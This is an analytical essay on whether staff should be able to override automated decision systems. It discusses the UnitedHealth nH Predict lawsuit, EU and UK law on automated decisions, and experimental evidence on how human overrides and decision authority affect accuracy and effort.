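In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. Citing the news site STAT, they say that managers set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, staff would have had more room in any one case. A worker with 100 such patients could have allowed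 20 extra days in total, but one patient who needed 20 more days would have used them all.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only about 122 doctors can deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of these doctors. The company says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

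This arrangement formally favours patients, because care continues if either the coordinator or the doctor approves it. In practice, it protects them only if coordinators feel free to approve care, and a target like the one alleged would discourage them from doing so whenever a stay ran past the prediction.

The company's own account also gives the software some influence. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be there, though UnitedHealth says the final schedule depends on their clinical judgement. An earlier review lets the insurer stop paying sooner, so the prediction could shorten stays even if every doctor who signed a denial had ignored it.

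The best-known figure in the case, an "error rate" of 90%, is weaker than it sounds. The families infer it from the share of denials that they believe insurers or judges reverse on appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal, but that number comes from a study of a different insurance market. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about 10% of all refusals were overturned. As with the reviews of Australian home care decisions, the true error rate is unknown, because it depends on the cases nobody appealed. It could be anywhere from about 10%, if all of those refusals were correct, to about 98%, if none was.

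A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because the two arrived together, the increase could have come from either. That matters less to someone who thinks authority lies with designers and managers, because UnitedHealth's managers chose both.

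No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealth had promised members in writing that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court may therefore have to consider whether a doctor who signs a denial has made the decision, a question close to the distinction between formal and real authority.

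The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, a ruling on evidence, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' judgement, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data and rules. The families will therefore learn more about staff targets than about the tool's formula, but that may be enough, because their case depends on how staff had to treat the prediction.

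Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins later gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may move because on 1 September she let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the families until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Minute Entry*). The families had opposed the amendment as more than a year late. They describe it as a "filed-rate" defence, an argument that generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would alter a price regulators have approved (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

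### When a score counts as the decision

European law deals more directly with advice that staff nearly always follow. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

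The word "solely" leaves a loophole. Green points out that an organisation could try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. European regulators said in 2018 that a token gesture would not count as human involvement, but a harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it.

The EU's Court of Justice considered that problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

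The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation it couldn't give, while the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

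The judgment comes close to writing the third view into law, because it focuses on the organisation whose output determines the decision rather than on the person who signs it. Later the same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to an algorithm that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. Green had criticised the Austrian employment service for praising the algorithm's precision while calling it only a "second opinion". The court held that leaving the final decision to an adviser did not settle the case, and sent it back to a lower court to establish how strongly the scores guided advisers.

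"Draws strongly" is still a vague test. A lender that follows a score in 99% of cases would presumably meet it, but one that follows it in 70% might have relied on it heavily or might just have agreed with it. A score that meets the test isn't necessarily unlawful, because the organisation can still rely on one of the exceptions. The main protection it must then offer is often intervention by a person, which Green distrusts as a safeguard.

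A second judgment makes it easier to find out how an automated system reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data to produce the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

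Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may use solely automated decisions. The new text would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It would keep the word "solely", so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* would still matter.

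Britain has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without fitting them into the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, and organisations judging this must consider how far they relied on profiling. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, because the judgment came after the UK left the EU.

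### The rare grave case

An obvious objection to the third view is that a right staff seldom use can still matter enormously to a few people. In an agency that handles a million cases a year, an override rate of 0.58% means 5,800 changed results. If even 50 of those kept someone from losing a home or going without urgent care, it would be odd to call the right worthless. Changing the system may help far more people, but the Polish profiles lasted about five years, and a person in danger can't wait that long.

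Bovens and Zouridis accept much of this. They worry that rigid software can be arbitrary in its own way, because it ignores relevant facts. They recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it would produce a plainly unjust result, and suggest that agencies guarantee a personal assessment to anyone who asks. Green is more sceptical of overrides, but still cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors.

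The objection assumes that staff will act when a case is serious enough. Some probably would, since a clerk who lets a minor mistake pass to avoid an argument with her manager may risk that argument for someone about to become homeless. But she has to notice the danger first, and she may miss it if she has no time to think about the result.

Managers can also make it hardest for employees to override the system in serious cases. Under a target like the one alleged at UnitedHealth, approving one extra day for a patient barely affects an employee's figures, but approving 20 more days for a patient with severe complications could ruin them. For the right to override to be useful in such cases, managers would have to exclude those cases from the target.

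## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

Much of the dispute over whether staff should have to follow a system's result depends on whether their overrides improve decisions, which researchers can measure. Studies from shops, recruitment and bail courts find that overrides make decisions worse on average. But some staff do better than the system, overrides help with some kinds of case, and staff at one child-welfare hotline caught many of a faulty system's mistakes.

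### Outcomes that nobody sees

The most direct test is to let staff override the system in some cases, require them to follow it in others, and compare the outcomes. A retailer can test stock decisions this way because its accounts show the profit under either arrangement. The comparison is much harder when the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether the defendant would have turned up to court if released, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome they use to check a prediction.

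Whether overrides helped can depend on the missing outcomes, as in this invented example. A judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release. They agree on 70, nine of whom go on to offend, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. Three of the judge's other ten also offend, so her rate is 12 in 80, or 15%. The algorithm's other ten are people she kept in jail. Its rate would have been between 11% (9 in 80) and 24% (19 in 80), depending on how many of those ten would have offended if released. Her overrides helped if more than three would have, but the court's records can't show how many.

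A perceptive judge jails people partly for reasons that the score leaves out. If researchers assume that the ten jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, they could make the algorithm look safer than it is.

A fair comparison also holds the number of people released constant, as the example does. If a lenient judge releases 90 people and an algorithm releases 80, more of the judge's 90 may commit crimes, even if she is better at telling who is dangerous.

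Short trials can also mislead, because staff may treat a system differently after using it for months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore records whether a trial took steps to measure the effects of repeated use.

### Car parts and call centres

A retailer of replacement car parts tested how profits changed when its merchants could overrule the software that made its stock decisions. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*).

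Merchants' overrides raised profits on products in their growth stage, when sales are still climbing, and lowered them on mature and declining products. This is probably because the software learns from past sales, and a new product has few. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when its brakes wear out, before this shows up in the sales figures. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the figures probably already reflect most of what the merchant knows.

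The overall loss therefore depends partly on this retailer's mix of products, and a retailer that sold mostly new products might have gained from overrides by the same merchants.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied recruitment at 15 firms for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The study measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, which mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and half of the recruits left within about 99 days. The ratings helped predict how long recruits would stay. On average, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows stayed 18 days longer than reds.

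Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant who remained unhired. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Some managers made far more exceptions than others at the same location. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those recruits should have stayed longer.

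Selective labels are a problem here as well, because a firm never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. The researchers partly got around this by studying applicants whom managers passed over one month but hired later. The exceptions that departed furthest from the test were the most clearly mistaken. Applicants rated green who had first lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows who had done so stayed about 12% longer. When a manager had preferred a yellow to a green, the green stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

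Managers might have made exceptions to hire people who would work harder, even if those people left sooner. The researchers checked output figures for about 62,000 workers and found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour.

The study was observational, since no firm took discretion away from some managers and left it with others. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would appear to have made an exception. That probably doesn't explain the result, which held in applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires.

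The study also gives some support to advisory systems. At locations with an average rate of exceptions, introducing the test lengthened workers' time in the job by about 26%, even though managers remained free to ignore it. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was about 9%. Fewer exceptions would probably have helped more, but comparing managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few cannot show that the best number was zero.

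### The few judges who beat the algorithm

The most careful attempt to solve the selective labels problem is Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025). It compares judges' bail decisions with what an algorithm would have decided, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020.

The algorithm was a points table that turned facts such as a defendant's age and previous arrests into risk scores and recommended either release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Judges were legally required to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, so the researchers could evaluate the judges and the algorithm by the same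 standard.

The solution relied on the court's rotating shifts, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show how people whom a stricter judge would have jailed behave when released. For all defendants below a given score, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who went on to offend or miss court. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate what that share would be if the algorithm released everyone below that score. They repeated this for different scores to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

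Without the rota, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase over the average rate. About 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure has a wide margin of error.

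The researchers also estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have offended or missed court if judges had released everyone. The rate among those whom judges actually released was higher, at 15.9%. Taken at face value, this means that the jailed defendants were, on average, less likely to offend or miss court than the released ones. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but even if the rates were equal, the judges as a group would have jailed thousands of people without managing to pick out the riskier ones.

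The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, made better decisions than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well. The more skilled judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of similar risk more equally than the algorithm would have.

These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and in similar-looking cases, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

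A court would have struggled to identify the better judges. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no clear difference, although former police officers were less likely to be among the more skilled. Even with hundreds of cases each, most judges' results were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

The study is strong evidence against overrides by people who know little more than what is in the file. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A home care assessor who spends hours with an applicant has a much better chance of learning information the system doesn't have.

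### What staff know that the system does not

The skilled judges, and most likely the merchants with new products, benefited from knowing things the system did not. Angelova and colleagues cite another example, a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. This may be because they know more, and a doctor choosing her own medication also has a strong reason to choose well.

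People who have such knowledge may still not combine it well with a system's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a 2021 review of 53 articles that each measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. A larger analysis from 2024 found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

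In a November 2026 revision of their paper, McLaughlin and Spiess argue that the advice itself is often badly designed. When an algorithm gives its best guess in every case, people will sometimes abandon a judgement they had good reason to make. In an online experiment, participants made 25 decisions in an invented hiring task, and the kind of advice each one received was randomly varied. Participants did best with advice from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. Those participants outperformed both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone.

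Many of the older results come from studies of simple systems, such as the points table in the bail study. A more sophisticated model alone might not have changed much, since Angelova and colleagues found that the table predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model. Current language models could make more difference because they can read case notes, though staff would still know things they couldn't easily put into words.

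### When staff have other aims

Someone who knows more than the system may still use that knowledge for purposes the organisation doesn't share. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a study in which Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to rate an imaginary employee with help from an algorithm. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. The reluctant managers worried about damaging their relationship with the employee, not about technical flaws in the algorithm.

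Managers were no more willing to use a low rating when they could adjust the final score, but letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of low ratings to 63%, which closed the gap. Managers felt they understood the algorithm better after changing its weights. However, the experiment measured whether they used the rating, not whether it was right, and a manager who can change the weights may be able to produce the score she already wanted.

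Selective overrides of this kind can bias a system whose mistakes were balanced. Suppose an algorithm rates ten employees too low and ten too high. If managers correct only the ratings that are too low, the number of errors halves, but every remaining error favours the employee. If bonuses come from a fixed pot, correctly rated colleagues then lose money to the ten the algorithm overrated.

Judges can also be selective about which recommendations they follow. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite research on Maryland courts, where clerical errors sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations than mistakenly harsh ones. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race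 helped to predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The departures were associated with longer sentences for black people.

Self-protection can also make staff override too rarely, as a model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows. Suppose a judge thinks that a crime by someone she has released is three times as bad as jailing someone harmless. She should then release anyone whose risk of offending is no more than 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. But if the algorithm recommended jail, a crime would also bring her public blame, which she considers four times as bad as jailing someone harmless. Her limit falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. She will now jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 20% after considering the algorithm's recommendation, even though she believes that releasing him would be better for everyone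 except herself.

The same fear of blame may make judges more lenient when the algorithm recommends leniency. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with recommendations giving judges some protection from blame when a release goes wrong.

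Overrides that hurt an organisation may still be good for other people. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 people play competing firms in pairs. In each round, both firms set a price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no more than 4. A hundred participants set their own prices. Another hundred could hand all their pricing to an algorithm, but couldn't take it back until the next game. The last hundred could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

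The algorithm had learned on its own to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as the other firm did. If the other firm undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then went back to 4. Participants knew that they could not earn more by trying to exploit it than by cooperating.

About 82% of participants chose to use the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53% when using it meant handing over control completely. But their overrides removed most of the algorithm's benefit, measured by average profit per firm in each round.

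| Firms using the algorithm | Full control for the algorithm | Recommendations with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 each | 69 each |
| Only one | 57 for the user, 95 for the other | 61 for each |
| Neither | 50 each | 70 each |

Some of the overrides backfired. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, participants often charged more, presumably because 1 looked like a bad price. But the algorithm would end the price war only after both firms had charged 1, so these overrides prolonged it.

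Customers benefited from this. By the last game, the average price was 3.1 when no algorithm was available, 2.7 when firms could hand over control and 2.2 when they could override recommendations. The firms had no costs, so their profits fell by whatever customers saved. A shareholder would therefore consider these overrides mistakes, but a competition regulator would welcome them.

The table overstates what the algorithm alone achieved, because participants chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with. Participants also had no private knowledge of the market that might have justified an override. But the experiment shows that committing to a system can be risky when others do not. Firms that gave the algorithm full control earned far less than rivals who kept setting prices by hand, because many of those rivals repeatedly undercut them.

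### When the system is faulty

The case for following a system depends on the system working as its designers intended. Automatic pricing has sometimes gone badly wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes a textbook priced at $23 million and thousands of products priced at a penny. The penny prices cost some small sellers as much as £100,000. A shop assistant with no special expertise could have corrected these prices. Errors in a risk score are much harder to spot, because almost any number looks plausible.

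A fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested whether staff could spot errors, and Green cited the case as evidence that overrides sometimes work. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked the report for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

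The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some of its inputs, often as zero. Many scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff took the tool seriously. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the others. They also noticed many of its mistakes. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The county decided that the family needed its services after more than half of the social workers' visits that followed an underestimated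 score, compared with 15% of the other visits in that range.

Reports that should have carried the investigation mark were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. If the county had required staff to follow the displayed score, many of the children in those reports would have had no visit.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the top range of scores, an overestimate made little difference to what they did. This might be because dropping a marked report meant going to a supervisor, or because staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger.

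De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the county's records, which held the correct information that the tool had misread. Staff had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and people hired later might rely on it more. The tool didn't display the facts behind its scores. Displaying them might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded staff to trust the wrong facts and stop checking the records.

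The study compares staff decisions with the score a working tool would have given, which could itself be wrong about a child. The visits are a partial check, but nobody knows what social workers would have found in the homes they didn't visit. So the evidence that staff can protect people from a broken tool is much stronger than any evidence that they improve on a working one.

A score can also be unreliable when the system is working properly. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out that the prediction for a college applicant depends partly on modelling choices that have little to do with the applicant. Two equally defensible models might put her on opposite sides of a threshold. If reviewers follow the score closely, the arbitrary choice of model affects her outcome, even if the reviewers have the formal right to decide.

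Australia's home care assessors meet two of the conditions under which overrides tend to help. They learn a good deal about applicants that the tool never uses, and nobody trialled the final version of its algorithm before launch. Their aims are more of a concern, because an assessor who has spent an afternoon with a struggling applicant has good reason to want a higher level for her. If assessors behave like the managers in Lin, Cheng and Humphreys' study, they will raise the levels that are too low but leave many that are too high.

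## How the right to decide affects effort

Studies of overrides mostly treat what staff know as fixed. But an assessor who works harder learns more about an applicant, and she has less reason to work hard if nothing she finds can change the result. Athey and colleagues built their 2020 version of Aghion and Tirole's model around this problem. Their model implies that an organisation can sometimes gain by letting a worker decide even when an automated system would choose better. Athey told Miller (2020) that having the right to decide motivates people "to pay attention".

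### A shelf, a buyer and some software

Suppose a shop has one free shelf and hundreds of products that could go on it. Most would lose money, so the shelf stays empty unless somebody finds a profitable one. The shop's owner wants the most profitable product, but its buyer prefers one from a supplier she gets on with, which would be slightly less profitable.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
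|---|---|---|
| *B* | What the shop gains from its own favourite product | 1 |
| *b* | What the buyer gains from her favourite | 1 |
| *α* (alpha) | The share of *B* that the shop gets from the buyer's favourite | 0.9 or 0.6 |
| *β* (beta) | The share of *b* that the buyer gets from the shop's favourite | 0.5 |
| *E* | The chance that the software finds the shop's favourite | 0.5 |
| *e* | The buyer's effort, which is also her chance of finding out what the products are worth | She chooses it |

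The shop first decides whether the buyer or the software will have the final say. The buyer then decides how hard to research the products. If whoever has the final say finds nothing, the other's suggestion goes through.

| Who decides | Shop's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *e*²/2 |
| Software | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* | *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *e*²/2 |

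In the first row, the buyer picks her own favourite if her research succeeds, and otherwise accepts whatever the software found. In the second row, the shop's favourite goes on the shelf if the software finds it, and the buyer's research matters only if the software fails.

The term *e*²/2 is the cost of the buyer's effort, which rises faster the harder she works. Raising her chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 costs her 0.015, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.085. She stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. At effort *e*, a little more costs *e* per unit added (the derivative of *e*²/2), so her effort equals what she gains by succeeding.

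If the buyer has the final say, success gets her *b* instead of the *Eβb* she could expect from the software's suggestion. Her expected gain is (1 − *Eβ*)*b*, or 1 − 0.25, so her effort is 0.75. If the software has the final say, her success helps her only when the software has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. Her expected gain is (1 − *E*)*b*, or 0.5, so her effort is 0.5.

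| | Buyer decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's effort | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Shop's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| Shop's payoff if *α* = 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.65 |

When the shop likes the buyer's favourite nearly as much as its own, it does better to let her decide. When their tastes differ more, the extra effort isn't worth the worse choices, and the software should decide. The two arrangements are equally good at *α* = 0.75. (The working paper also gives a shortcut formula for this comparison, but it appears to have a ratio upside down, so it is safer to work from the payoffs.)

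The buyer's advantage at *α* = 0.9 comes entirely from effort. If she worked equally hard whoever had the final say, the shop could never lose by giving it to the software. Who decides would matter only when both had found something, and the software would then pick the shop's favourite rather than hers.

### How better software can leave the shop worse off

Suppose *α* is 0.9 and the software has the final say. If the software finds the best product 20% of the time, the buyer's effort is 0.8 and the shop's payoff is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.776. If an upgrade raises the software's success rate to 40%, her effort falls to 0.6 and the shop's payoff falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.724. The software succeeds more often, but the buyer makes less effort and her work counts less often, and together these lower the shop's payoff by more than the software's extra successes raise it.

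With no software, the shop would get 0.9, because the buyer would work hard enough to succeed every time. The software has to succeed about 89% of the time before the shop does better with it in charge than with no software.

This result depends heavily on how the buyer responds to the software. If effort were twice as burdensome for her, she would succeed only half the time without software, and every improvement in the software would help the shop. Athey and colleagues' general condition is similar: better software always benefits the organisation if the worker's effort responds weakly to it, or if the worker's aims are far enough from the organisation's.

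Better software also reduces the buyer's effort when she keeps the final say, though only half as much in this example, because she only half likes what it would choose. A model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that staff can slacken without any conflict of aims. Suppose a worker would be right 85% of the time on her own and the system is right 80% of the time. If a correct decision is worth €1 to her and thinking the case through takes effort she values at 10 cents, she will accept the system's advice, because thinking would gain her only 5 cents on average. The paper proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions. That might restore effort, but too large a bonus could reward people for ignoring good advice.

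Athey and colleagues suggest a stranger remedy called "antagonistic AI". If the worker has the final say and responds strongly to incentives, the organisation can choose a system whose suggestions she dislikes. In the shop, lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the buyer's effort to 0.95 and the shop's payoff from 0.80 to 0.88, provided the software's choices remain as good for the shop. Miller describes how this might work in recruitment. Managers who like to hire people resembling themselves might read every application more carefully if an unbiased system kept recommending others. But they would be working harder to get their own way, which would not help a firm trying to remove bias. If the firm let the system overrule them, the managers could lose motivation.

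### Effort under a binding output or a veto

Software with the final say sometimes finds nothing, so the buyer still has something to do. Australia's home care algorithm, by contrast, always returns a level. In the model's terms, an assessor who must adopt that level would put no effort into working out the right one herself, because she would gain nothing from it.

An approval requirement has a more lopsided effect on effort. If the assessor sees the system's result first, another hour with the applicant can't reverse a refusal, but it might turn up a reason to refuse someone the system approved. Her extra effort can therefore change the outcome only by denying someone funding.

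In both cases her effort still matters because it affects the answers she enters, which the model leaves out by treating *E* as fixed. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It compared ways of valuing more than 41,600 properties for tax in Dakar, Senegal's capital. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, tax officials estimated the values themselves. In another 47, an algorithm calculated them from satellite images and features officials had recorded on site. In those same neighbourhoods, the researchers also applied a second algorithm that used no information from officials. They judged all three methods against valuations by certified professionals.

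The algorithm that used officials' observations reduced the average error by 45% compared with officials' own estimates, and the one that ignored these observations reduced it by 56%. The first algorithm had fitted better on the data the designers used to build the algorithms, but it lost this advantage in the field because officials entered wrong information about the properties.

The study doesn't show that officials made these mistakes because the algorithm had taken the decision away from them. Their own valuations were poor too, mainly because they didn't know what expensive properties were worth. They undervalued such properties even in an exercise with photographs, where they gained nothing by doing so. Knebelmann and colleagues found that more training or practice would not have improved the valuations much. Giving people authority in order to encourage effort achieves little if the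 effort doesn't lead to knowledge. Officials were, however, less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties. Their overall accuracy also came much closer to the algorithm's when they had met the owner or the property was rented.

### Whether people slacken in practice

Few researchers have tested what happens to effort when a system takes over the right to decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on work with AI, found only nine pieces of direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Most experiments leave the person in charge and vary either the system's quality or whether people see its output.

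In the best-known study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. They judged only whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills survey. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from a system and were told roughly how accurate it was. The estimates below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

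| System's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% system, as the theory predicts. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no system. The weaker system seems to have increased recruiters' care more than the better one reduced it. All the groups opened about the same number of sections in each application.

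The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance, and it was clearer only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would recur but is more optimistic about the result on time. He notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in several ways, such as whether they made "a few" or "some" mistakes, so it is unclear what recruiters were reacting to. He adds that recruiters with the better system would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. On that evidence, an employer who wanted accurate screening would do better to require recruiters to follow the better system than to give them a worse one to keep them alert.

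A larger experiment also found that people made less effort, but that this did little harm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements were true, sometimes showing them a language model's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Participants consulted outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the estimate, compared with 69% when they didn't. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3% with the estimate, because it helped more than the lost effort hurt.

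Agarwal and colleagues did better by dividing the decisions. The model decided alone when its confidence was high, and people judged only the rest, so they spent effort only where their judgement affected the outcome. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the model alone. However, the experiment used a language model from 2024. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimate that with a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the model.

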